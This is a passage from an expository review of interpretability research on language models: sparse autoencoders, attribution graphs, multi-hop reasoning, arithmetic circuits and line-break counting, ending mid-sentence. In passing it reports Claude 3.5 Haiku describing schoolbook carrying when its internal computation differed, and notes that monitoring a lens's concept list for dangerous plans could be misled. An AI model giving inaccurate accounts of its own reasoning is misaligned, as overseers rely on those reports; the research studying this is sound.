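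Average entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones in trained models. It tended to be lower in the random models, and their features did not become more complex with depth. This supports the view that later layers of trained models contain more abstract features. The label scores had not shown this difference between trained and random models.

Entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction. It was consistently high in the control with random embeddings, where features were active at many tokens for no reason that a label could capture. A feature for a real idea can also have low entropy if people nearly always express that idea with the same word. Combining entropy with the label score is more informative. In random models, features spread over more tokens generally had worse labels. The best candidates for ideas are the features in trained models that were active at many different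 tokens and still matched their labels well. Heap and colleagues argue that a good average score cannot show that SAEs have found learned computation, though they do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models. They recommend that researchers routinely run the same test on a random network.

### Features that last longer than a word

If trained models contain abstract information, SAEs may be failing to capture it. Bhalla and colleagues say that SAEs on large models often find features like one in Gemma-2-2b labelled "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences". They attribute this to the training method, which treats each token's vector as an unrelated example and so does not particularly favour features that stay active across many tokens. In a sentence about photosynthesis, for example, a feature for plant biology should stay active throughout, while a feature for plural nouns should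 be active only at words such as "plants".

Their temporal SAE therefore reserves a fifth of its features for high-level information. These features have to reconstruct the vector as well as they can on their own, and the rest fill in what is missing. An extra term in the loss compares the high-level strengths $z_t$ at one token with those at the token before:

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(z_t,\,z_{t-1})}}{\sum_j e^{s(z_t,\,z^{(j)}_{t-1})}}.$$

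Here $s$ is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and the sum runs over all texts $j$ in the training batch, including the current one. With one other text in the batch, a similarity of 0.9 to the previous token and 0.1 to the other text gives a loss of 0.37. If both similarities are 0.9, the loss rises to 0.69. The term therefore rewards features that stay active within a passage, but not features that are equally active everywhere.

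The resulting high-level features changed less abruptly than the corresponding features of an ordinary SAE, scoring 0.10 against 0.15 on Gemma-2-2b (lower is smoother), and reconstruction was about as good. In a text that joined passages from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and the Bhagavad Gita, the most active temporal features changed at the joins, while those of the ordinary SAE fluctuated from token to token and were active across all three texts.

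Smoothness is weak evidence by itself, because the SAE is trained directly for it. Stronger evidence is that simple classifiers predicted the subject of an exam question better from the temporal features than from ordinary ones, even though the SAE was trained without subject labels. They predicted parts of speech as well, or nearly as well, from the temporal features. The researchers also steered the model with 30 features. Strong steering with ordinary SAE features often made the model repeat particular tokens, while temporal features changed what the text was about with less damage to its coherence, although another LLM did the grading, with some manual checks.

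Bhalla and colleagues then used the features to examine a dataset in which people had chosen between pairs of chatbot answers. As expected, features for crime and violence were more active in the rejected answers, but so were seemingly irrelevant features for formal language and quotations. Raters often had to choose between a harmful answer and a short, useless one, and preferred the useless one, so the rejected answers tended to be longer and contain more quotations. Locating concepts was enough to expose this problem in the data without finding a circuit, but it did not explain how the model computes any of the features.

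Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Priors in Time* by analysing the SAE loss. The loss is a sum of separate terms for each token, which is equivalent to assuming that the concepts at one position are independent of those at the next and that every position needs roughly the same number of concepts. Real activations fit neither assumption. The activations of the previous 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations, and activations became more complex as a text went on.

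One study divided the activations of Gemma-2-2b into slowly changing and quickly changing parts of equal energy, and measured how closely different methods matched each part. The study's own method splits every activation vector into a predictable part, built from earlier positions, and a novel part, which is the remainder.

| Representation | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
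| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Ordinary SAEs mainly captured the quickly changing information. This also showed in sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb and "the old" is its subject. Grouping the words by their SAE codes suggested the misleading reading, about an old man, while grouping them by the predictable part of the activations gave the correct one. The activations therefore contained the information needed for the correct reading, but the SAE codes did not reveal it.

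Lubana and colleagues apply the sparsity penalty only to the novel part, so the slow information in the predictable part doesn't come as a short list of features that someone could label. Lasting a long time is also a poor definition of an idea, since the carried 1 in an addition is abstract but matters only briefly. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each feature its own timescale, to address the related problem that features last for different lengths of time.

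### Small circuits without a dictionary

All these methods are based on the assumption that neurons are a poor starting point. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by counting the units Llama 3.1 8B needs to choose the right verb form. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has".

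Earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the values that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, after the matrix $W_2$ has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, just before that matrix, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat favours aligning useful information with individual neurons. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect on the answer closed most of the remaining gap with SAEs. The method holds the nonlinear parts of the computation fixed at their values for the current prompt, so it needs only a single backward pass.

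A circuit of about 200 neurons almost reproduced the model's preference between the two verbs, and removing those neurons nearly eliminated it. Circuits built from SAE features were not clearly smaller. The researchers found a similar pattern in two Gemma-2 models. Neurons also did well when the method for finding them used only the original sentences, without matching versions that changed the noun from plural to singular. The test still scored one verb against another.

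This weakens the case that finding circuits requires dictionaries. Neurons are part of the model, so they require no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues conclude that anyone proposing a new dictionary method should compare it with neurons.

The result doesn't refute superposition, however, because it concerns how few units can control a behaviour, not whether each unit has a single meaning. A neuron that helps choose "have" over "has" here may do something unrelated in another text. The model may even spread the simple distinction between singular and plural widely, since some 200 neurons are needed for it. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that reasonably complete circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them. A dictionary may still help with that if its features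 stand for more than single words.

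## Answering through an unstated intermediate step

To explain an answer that takes several steps, researchers have to show how one feature leads to another. The usual test case is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A person would recall that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so it is an intermediate value, like the 1 carried in a sum. Researchers call each lookup a hop and the item that links two hops, here Texas, the bridge entity.

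A right answer doesn't prove that a model made both hops. Dallas and Austin often occur together in text, so a model could have learned to associate them directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the unstated step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used attribution graphs, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described at the same time in *Circuit Tracing*.

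### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph covers one prompt and one output token. The researchers make it in six steps:

1. Replace the MLP layers. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a transcoder whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at an average token.
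2. Add error terms. For the prompt under study, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model's run and hold them fixed. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
4. Prune the graph, keeping the parts with the most influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.
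5. Group features with related meanings by hand, for example all those about Texas.
6. Test the result by changing the same features in the original model.

The third step is simple arithmetic, because fixing the attention patterns (and some rescaling) makes every direct connection linear. If an earlier feature $s$ has strength $a_s$ and a connection of weight $w_{s \to t}$ to a later feature $t$, it contributes $a_s w_{s \to t}$. The total input to $t$ is the sum

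$$u_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s \to t}.$$

In an example with invented figures, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2 from a Texas feature (strength 4 × weight 0.5), 1.2 from a feature that promotes capitals in general (3 × 0.4), 0.3 directly from a Dallas feature, and 0.5 from error terms. The total is 4, so half of it comes from the Texas feature and an eighth from the error terms, which nobody can interpret. The researchers can repeat the calculation for the Texas feature and work back to the words of the prompt. They can't do this for an error term because it has no inputs in the graph, so any path that reaches one ends there.

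### Replacing Texas with California

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, Dallas features activate Texas features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Both groups then raise the score of "Austin", partly through features specific to that word. Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so this shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

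The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those that promote capitals largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. The researchers had chosen the labels and groups before measuring these effects, which left less room to fit the explanation to the results.

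They then ran the same analysis on a prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified a group of California features. When they suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain this, since the prompt still contained "Dallas". Later parts of the network must have looked up the capital of whichever state the features represented. Swaps with places other than US states sometimes required stronger activation, which suggests that this second lookup works best with states.

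The experiment measures a single output token, and Oakland takes the same place in the prompt as Dallas. But the internal features are less tied to a particular word. One of the Texas features, for instance, is active on text about the state's law and government. The main weakness is that the experiment uses one prompt. The researchers describe their case studies as proofs that a mechanism exists in a specific context, with no guarantee that it operates elsewhere.

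### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that they got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and the researchers think even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Part of the problem is reconstruction error. For Haiku, the largest transcoder had a normalised error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also tested a replacement model without correction, using a smaller 18-layer model. On prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, the replacement chose the same next token 50% of the time. Error terms can also hide a whole computation. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly every node at the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

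The method also takes the attention patterns as given. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph links the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally" but omits why an attention head attended to that word, which is that "Sally" had followed "Aunt" before. Researchers had already worked out this induction rule in much smaller models. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model chose B because B had been marked as correct, but not how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

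Long chains are less reliable than short ones. The researchers changed features in both the replacement model and the original and compared the effects. One layer later the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Tests on the original model are also coarse, since they usually change many features at once, at whichever layer gives the largest effect. Because a cross-layer feature can stand in for a series of similar features, the graph can also misrepresent the order of the model's steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the graph hid a series of steps in which features for the city and Denmark seemed to reinforce each other.

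An answer of fifty tokens would need fifty graphs and some way to combine them. Even after pruning, a single graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

Researchers have since worked on the attention problem. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and added it to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* looks in the original model, rather than a replacement model, for the signals that cause each head to attend where it does.

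### How many hops models manage in silence

The Dallas result gives little evidence of how often models can make a second hop. In an earlier study, from 2024, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues examined whether language models perform such reasoning internally. They found better evidence for the first hop than for the second, with large differences between types of question.

*ImplicitHop* (2026) measures the ability in 15 models with written reasoning switched off. Three of them, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, answered questions built from chains of facts in Wikidata, a public database. The researchers varied the number of hops and where the model had to find the facts:

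| Source of the facts | Result |
|---|---|
| Memory | 37–64% correct at two hops, at most 12% from four hops |
| Prompt, with invented names | At least 94% correct up to three hops; at six hops, 29% for Kimi and chance level for the others |
| Prompt, with real names | 36–71% correct at six hops |

The models could recall every individual fact in the memory questions, but they still missed between a third and two thirds of the two-hop questions. They would have answered nearly all of them if they could reliably use the result of one lookup in the next. The Dallas question may therefore be an easy case, because its bridge entity is well known and a shortcut helps the model reach the answer.

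Invented names rule out shortcuts, since no training text could have linked the first name in a chain to the last. The models still did well up to three hops, so they can combine facts given in the prompt. Real names helped at six hops, perhaps partly because the models could skip some steps.

Models can still fail when the prompt contains the facts they need. In a separate test on artificial graphs, the same three models named a neighbour of the starting node 99–100% of the time but a node two links away only 9–40% of the time. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, matched three more people to them by year of birth, and asked when someone in the second group was born. The models were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing among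 the three years, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. Success at two hops depends heavily on the model and on how the question presents the facts, and a circuit found on one set of prompts may not apply to another.

### Why the second hop can come too late

One explanation for the failures from memory is that a transformer runs its layers once, in order. For example, a 40-layer model might recall state capitals in layers 15 to 25. If it has worked out "Texas" by layer 12, those layers can look up Austin. But if a more obscure description replaces "the state containing Dallas", the model might not work out "Texas" until layer 28, after the layers that recall capitals have run. The model has both facts but can't combine them unless it also stores the capital in a later layer.

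Biran and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). They tested it by patching the vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model another chance to use what it had computed. This corrected many of the wrong answers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), in its review of earlier work, likewise describes models that retrieve the right bridge entity but often fail to use it in their higher layers. Writing the word "Texas" has an effect similar to patching the vector back, because the word then enters the next run at the first layer.

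The explanation also suggests why recall gets worse with every hop, since each hop needs its own set of layers after those used for the last. It may apply less to facts in the prompt, which attention heads at many depths can reach. But this order of layers is disputed. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) tests whether models resolve two-, three- and four-hop questions one hop after another through the layers, and looks for other mechanisms that could explain what this account does not.

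### A logic problem with all the facts in the prompt

Models that have the facts in front of them still need to find the relevant ones. *A Implies B* (2024) traces how they do this in a small logic problem. The prompt contains rules, facts and a question. One example, slightly reworded, is:

- Rules: If A or B is true, so is C. If D is true, so is E.
- Facts: A and D are true, and B is false.
- Question: Is C true or false?

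After four or six solved examples, the model has to write a short proof, starting with "A is true". The researchers studied the model just before it writes the first word of the proof. To choose "A", the model must find the rule that ends in C, find the facts relevant to that rule, and pick the fact that determines whether C is true. The word "A" shows only the result of these steps.

The study covered Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, open models with 7, 9 and 27 billion parameters. To find the circuit, the researchers changed the question from C to E, which changes the right first word from "A" to "D". They then patched activations from one version into the other and measured the change in the difference between the two words' logits. In Gemma-2-9B, four families of attention heads stood out:

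1. Rule-locating heads act at the letter in the question and attend to the end of the matching rule. One of them places more than 85% of its attention on the right letter there.
2. Rule-moving heads carry this information to the end of the prompt.
3. Fact-processing heads attend to the relevant fact. One gives it about 60% of its attention within the problem.
4. Decision heads attend to the letter that will begin the proof, with about 80% of their attention on that single token.

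Patching these heads pushed the model towards "D", which is the evidence that they are necessary. To test whether they are also sufficient, the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit, and report that the output changed little. They also tested the role of each family of heads separately. For example, reversing the order of the two rules moves the matching rule but doesn't change the answer. If a head finds the rule by looking for the letter in the question, patching only its keys from the reordered prompt should make it attend to the wrong rule.

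These steps are dependent, since each family of heads uses what an earlier one found. The study's design is still tied to tokens in all the usual ways. It uses a fixed template and one-letter variables that are each a single token, and it scores the model at the first word of the proof. The heads' behaviour is more general, because they find the rule that ends in the letter asked about, whichever letter that is, just as the induction rule doesn't depend on the word "cat".

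Neither the circuit nor the models handle the whole problem. The researchers limited the two smaller models to rules with "or", on which Gemma-2-9B wrote about 83% of the proofs correctly and Mistral-7B 70%. Gemma-2-27B got 86% on the full problem, but the researchers could analyse it only in part because the analysis required so much computation. It has the same four families of heads, plus heads that deal with "and" and "or", and its steps seem to run somewhat more in parallel. Three-layer transformers trained only on this task were nearly perfect, but they mixed the steps together. A researcher who had studied only the three-layer models would have expected the wrong mechanism in the large ones, which is evidence against assuming that findings from simple cases carry over.

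Most MLP layers had little effect when patched, so the computation happens mostly in the attention heads. The Dallas graph, by contrast, breaks the MLP layers into features and holds attention fixed. On this logic problem, the original version of that method would probably have linked the "A" in the facts to the "A" in the answer without showing how the model selected it.

### Reading a word the model does not say

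The Texas swap was a single demonstration, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, tests such swaps on many questions. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes available for speech and reasoning once the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. The researchers looked for something that plays a similar role in Claude models, but their tests of unspoken steps don't depend on the comparison.

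Their tool is the Jacobian lens. For a vector inside the model, it produces a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. The researchers measure how a small change to the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, affects the final vectors at that position and later ones. They then average over positions and a thousand prompts:

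$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

Multiplying a vector by $J_\ell$ estimates the vector's usual effect on the final layer, and the model's output matrix converts the result into a score for every token. Averaging over prompts removes effects specific to one prompt, leaving a direction in the residual stream for each token in the vocabulary.

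On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8". At intermediate layers the lens shows "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the vector unchanged. The model then answered "6", the number of legs on an ant.

They repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, each time with a random replacement from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates measure how often the intervention works, not the share of questions that a model answers in two steps. Sonnet answered nearly all of the questions correctly without the intervention, so they are easier than those in *ImplicitHop*.

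The "spider" direction might already partly encode "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly, without a second hop. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves at different depths. In Sonnet, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. The model therefore seems to use "spider" before it has computed "8".

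The researchers also tested whether the direction stands for a word or an idea. To represent a concept such as China without relying on the lens, they averaged the activations from prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it. They then split this representation into a part made of a few lens directions, with roughly 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also prevented the remainder from altering the lens directions in later layers, its success rate fell to 6%. This suggests that the model represents the concept similarly across different wordings, and that the part of the representation that drives the answer is mostly the part the model could put into words.

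The model can also use the same direction to answer several questions. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent accordingly. Of the 192 such swaps tested with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

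Longer chains are harder to examine, but the researchers give one example with two unspoken values. Asked for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answers 49. The lens shows 21 reaching the top of the list first, at about 71% of the network's depth, then 42 about 8% later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that each value had its effect at about the depth where the lens showed it. For this calculation at least, these results fit the view that each step needs its own share of the layers.

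A word's appearance on the lens's list does not prove that the model is using the concept. When Sonnet read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared on the list whether the task was to continue the text or to name a famous author in the language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. The model evidently has another way to keep track of the language when it is continuing a text. Someone who monitored the list for signs of a dangerous plan could therefore be misled by concepts that play no part in the model's behaviour, or miss behaviour that doesn't depend on the listed concepts.

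The basic lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to notice that they belong together. The researchers suspect this explains some of the failed swaps, since the model's representation of a concept may not match any single word. An extension derives directions for longer words and phrases, though they expect it can be improved.

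The list also doesn't show how the model relates words like "spider", "legs" and "eight", and it could lose the order of the two people in "the teacher of the mayor". The lens therefore gives good evidence of which intermediate concept a model used on many two-hop questions. It doesn't show which components retrieved that concept or what caused it to appear, and the researchers leave both questions for further work.

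## Adding numbers and counting characters

The Jacobian lens showed that Opus 4.5 reached 21 and then 42 before getting to 49, but it didn't show how the model added 4 and 17. Researchers have explained addition most completely in a far smaller network that only does addition.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7, as on a clock with 113 hours. They trained their main model on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions and tested it on the rest.

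The model does the sum with angles. Its embedding of a number $a$ contains the cosine and sine of the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. If $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ are the two angles, the attention heads and the MLP layer combine them in line with two identities from school trigonometry:

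$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta.$$

The output matrices then compare the result with every candidate answer $c$, whose angle is $\gamma = w_k c$:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\,\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\,\sin\gamma.$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. An ordinary clock, with 12 hours of 30° each, gives a small example. To add 5 hours to 9 o'clock:

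1. Convert both numbers to angles. The 9 is at 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. The 5 is at 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5.
2. Combine them. The cosine of the sum is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These belong to the angle 60°, which is 2 o'clock.
3. Score the candidates. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbour 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

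With 113 numbers, a single circle gives some wrong answers nearly the same score as the right one. At $k = 14$, for instance, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The main model therefore adds the scores from five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is 8 too high would score about 1.4.

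Several kinds of evidence support this account. The matrix that converts the MLP's neurons into logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five circles. The predicted cosines and sines of $a+b$ explain over 90% of the variance in the neurons' activity along these directions. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits, and answers computed from that formula have a lower error than the model's own. Removing the ten directions made the model perform worse than treating all 113 answers as equally likely, while keeping only those directions improved its performance.

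The model first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones, then suddenly generalised after about 10,000 passes through the data, a pattern known as grokking. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation circuit had started to form after about 1,400 passes, long before accuracy on new examples rose sharply.

This result meets the 95% standard of Anwar and colleagues, but on the sort of toy problem they complained about. Even for this problem, the explanation lacks a detail about how the network multiplies cosines and sines, which the identities require. Later researchers who looked for the same method in larger models note that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate this computation in the network.

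The method also depends on looking for the right kind of regularity. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which studies multiplication modulo 113, notes that earlier work had suggested a messier algorithm than for addition. The paper instead writes each non-zero number as a power of a fixed base, so that multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. In these terms, the model again uses a few clean frequencies.

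### Heuristics, helices and parallel paths

Large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and researchers agree less about how they do it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used only numbers that fit in a single token and questions the models answered correctly. Using patching, they found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the middle and late MLP layers produce the answer.

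Many of the important neurons in those layers respond to simple patterns. One is strongly active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as the first number being even. Each neuron makes the right answer only slightly more likely, but many together are enough to pick it out. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it between a general algorithm and memorised answers.

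The researchers tested the idea by switching off all the neurons for one rule. Accuracy fell by 29% on average, from 95%, on questions where the rule applied, and by less on other questions. The other rules presumably kept the model from failing completely. Switching off neurons from several rules relevant to a question did much more damage than switching off as many neurons from irrelevant rules. On questions that Llama-3-8b got wrong, it had enough relevant neurons, but together they contributed slightly less to the right answer than on questions it got right.

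Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue instead that large models use a form of the clock method. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In these models, a number's vector lies close to a generalised helix, with a straight part and four circles:

$$h(a) \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

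The matrix $C$ places these nine values in the residual stream. The numbers 17 and 47 share a position on the circle with period 10 because they end in the same digit, but they are almost a third of a turn apart on the circle with period 100.

To test the fit in GPT-J, the researchers replaced the first number's vector with the helix formula's approximation of it. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. The helix worked less well for multiplying by 1.5, so the vectors probably contain other structure too. When GPT-J adds, attention heads move both helices to the final position, MLP layers 14–18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers build the new helix using trigonometric identities, but they could not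 isolate this step.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku with an attribution graph and found two parallel paths. One uses features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to estimate the sum as "near 92". The other combines a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. Nothing in the graph corresponds to the carried 1 of the schoolbook method, yet when the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers explain this mismatch by proposing that the model learned to describe addition from people's written descriptions, separately from learning to add.

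The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text without a plus sign. In one academic citation, the journal's volume number was 36 and the year before its first volume was 1959, so the publication year had to be 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. The model therefore uses the same feature in contexts that differ much more than paraphrases do, though the researchers don't know how it recognises that a citation requires addition.

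### Whether the accounts conflict

The three accounts partly describe the same thing at different levels. Nikankin and colleagues treat a neuron that is active for even numbers as a heuristic, but in Kantamneni and Tegmark's account it could be responding to the circle with period 2. The graph for 36 + 59 fits both descriptions. Its rough path resembles a set of range rules, and its last-digit path needs the information that the circle with period 10 encodes.

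The two teams disagree about whether the pieces form one procedure. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules and regard periodic features as only part of it. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an ordered computation, though they allow that it may be one of several methods the models use at once, and their evidence for it is weaker in Llama than in the other two models. Accuracy can't settle the disagreement, because GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right and its errors could come from either an incomplete set of rules or a general method carried out imprecisely.

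Their figures for completeness also measure different things:

| Account | Questions covered | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation in a small model | All sums modulo 113 | 95% of the variance in the logits |
| Bag of heuristics | Four operations, on questions answered correctly | Circuit keeps 96% of the right answer's relative logit; 91% of the most important neurons fit a named rule |
| Helix in GPT-J | Sums of numbers up to 99 | Formulas for the selected neurons give about 75% of the performance of their real values |
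| Parallel paths in Haiku | Individual prompts | No overall figure |

The 96% comes from a test that kept the circuit's own activations, which shows that the researchers found the right components but not that they understand them. The 75% comes from a harder test, in which formulas replaced the inputs to the selected neurons. These neurons are about 1% of the total, and with the rest held at their averages, the model answers only 80% of the prompts correctly. The best-tested explanation of addition in a large model therefore falls well short of the one for the small model, and it covers only sums whose answer is one token.

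### Counting characters to the end of a line

Many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines of limited width. To continue such a document, a model has to start a new line whenever the next word won't fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, each line is limited to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word would be "aluminum", which takes up ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a newline.

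A model receives each token as a number that doesn't show how many letters the token contains, so Haiku has to learn the length of every token. To decide where to break a line, it also has to count the characters in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

The count begins with attention heads in the first layer. Each of these heads attends to the last newline near the start of a line, and to recent tokens further on. This gives a rough measure of how many tokens the line contains. The head in effect multiplies that by the average token length, about four characters, and adjusts the result if recent tokens are unusually long or short. Different heads cover different stretches of the line. The combined output of five heads predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93 (where 1 is perfect), and 11 heads across the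 first two layers raise this to 0.97.

The researchers found ten features for the character count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. The ranges overlap, so the features divide up a continuous quantity. When they averaged the model's vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that lies almost entirely in six dimensions.

The curve makes it easier to detect the end of a line. An attention head compares vectors by multiplying them, and if counts lay along a straight line, the product of the count and the width would just keep growing. On a circle, which is a simplified version of the real curve, the head can rotate the count $i$ by a fixed offset $\epsilon$ before comparing it with the width $k$:

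$$\text{match} = \cos\bigl(\theta\,(i + \epsilon - k)\bigr).$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle for one character. The match is strongest when the line is $\epsilon$ characters short of its limit, whatever that limit is. One head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model uses several heads with different offsets. In later layers, it combines the remaining space with the length of the likely next word, and features that promote a newline activate if the word won't fit.

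To test whether the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the vector that represents 42 with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline.

The output of this task is a single token, so the study still examines a behaviour tied to one output token. The character count, however, doesn't correspond to any particular token. A line can reach 42 characters with different words and different numbers of tokens, and "42" appears nowhere in the text. The test used averages over many texts as replacement values, so it also didn't need a second prompt matched position by position. This mechanism is one of the clearest examples traced in a commercial model of a computation with an abstract variable, and it has several steps that depend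 on one another.

The explanation of how Haiku breaks lines is still incomplete. The researchers don't know how the model combines the lengths of earlier lines into one estimate of the width, and they give no figure for how much of the behaviour their full account explains. At first they used only patching and probes and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They found the right ones with the help of the attribution graph. They expect the geometric approach to be harder for concepts that, unlike a count, have no obvious scale. They chose line breaking partly because language models do it naturally and well, which may have made the mechanism unusually clear. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, an informal follow-up, found that size alone doesn't determine how well an open model predicts newlines.

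### Carrying across several digits

Longer arithmetic makes each digit of the answer depend on others. To multiply 47 by 38 on paper, a person starts with 7 × 8 = 56, writes 6 and carries 5. The next column is 4 × 8 + 7 × 3 + 5 = 58, which gives 8 and another carried 5. The last is 4 × 3 + 5 = 17, so the answer is 1786. In general, if $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits counted from the right, starting at zero, and $r_k$ is the carry into column $k$, then

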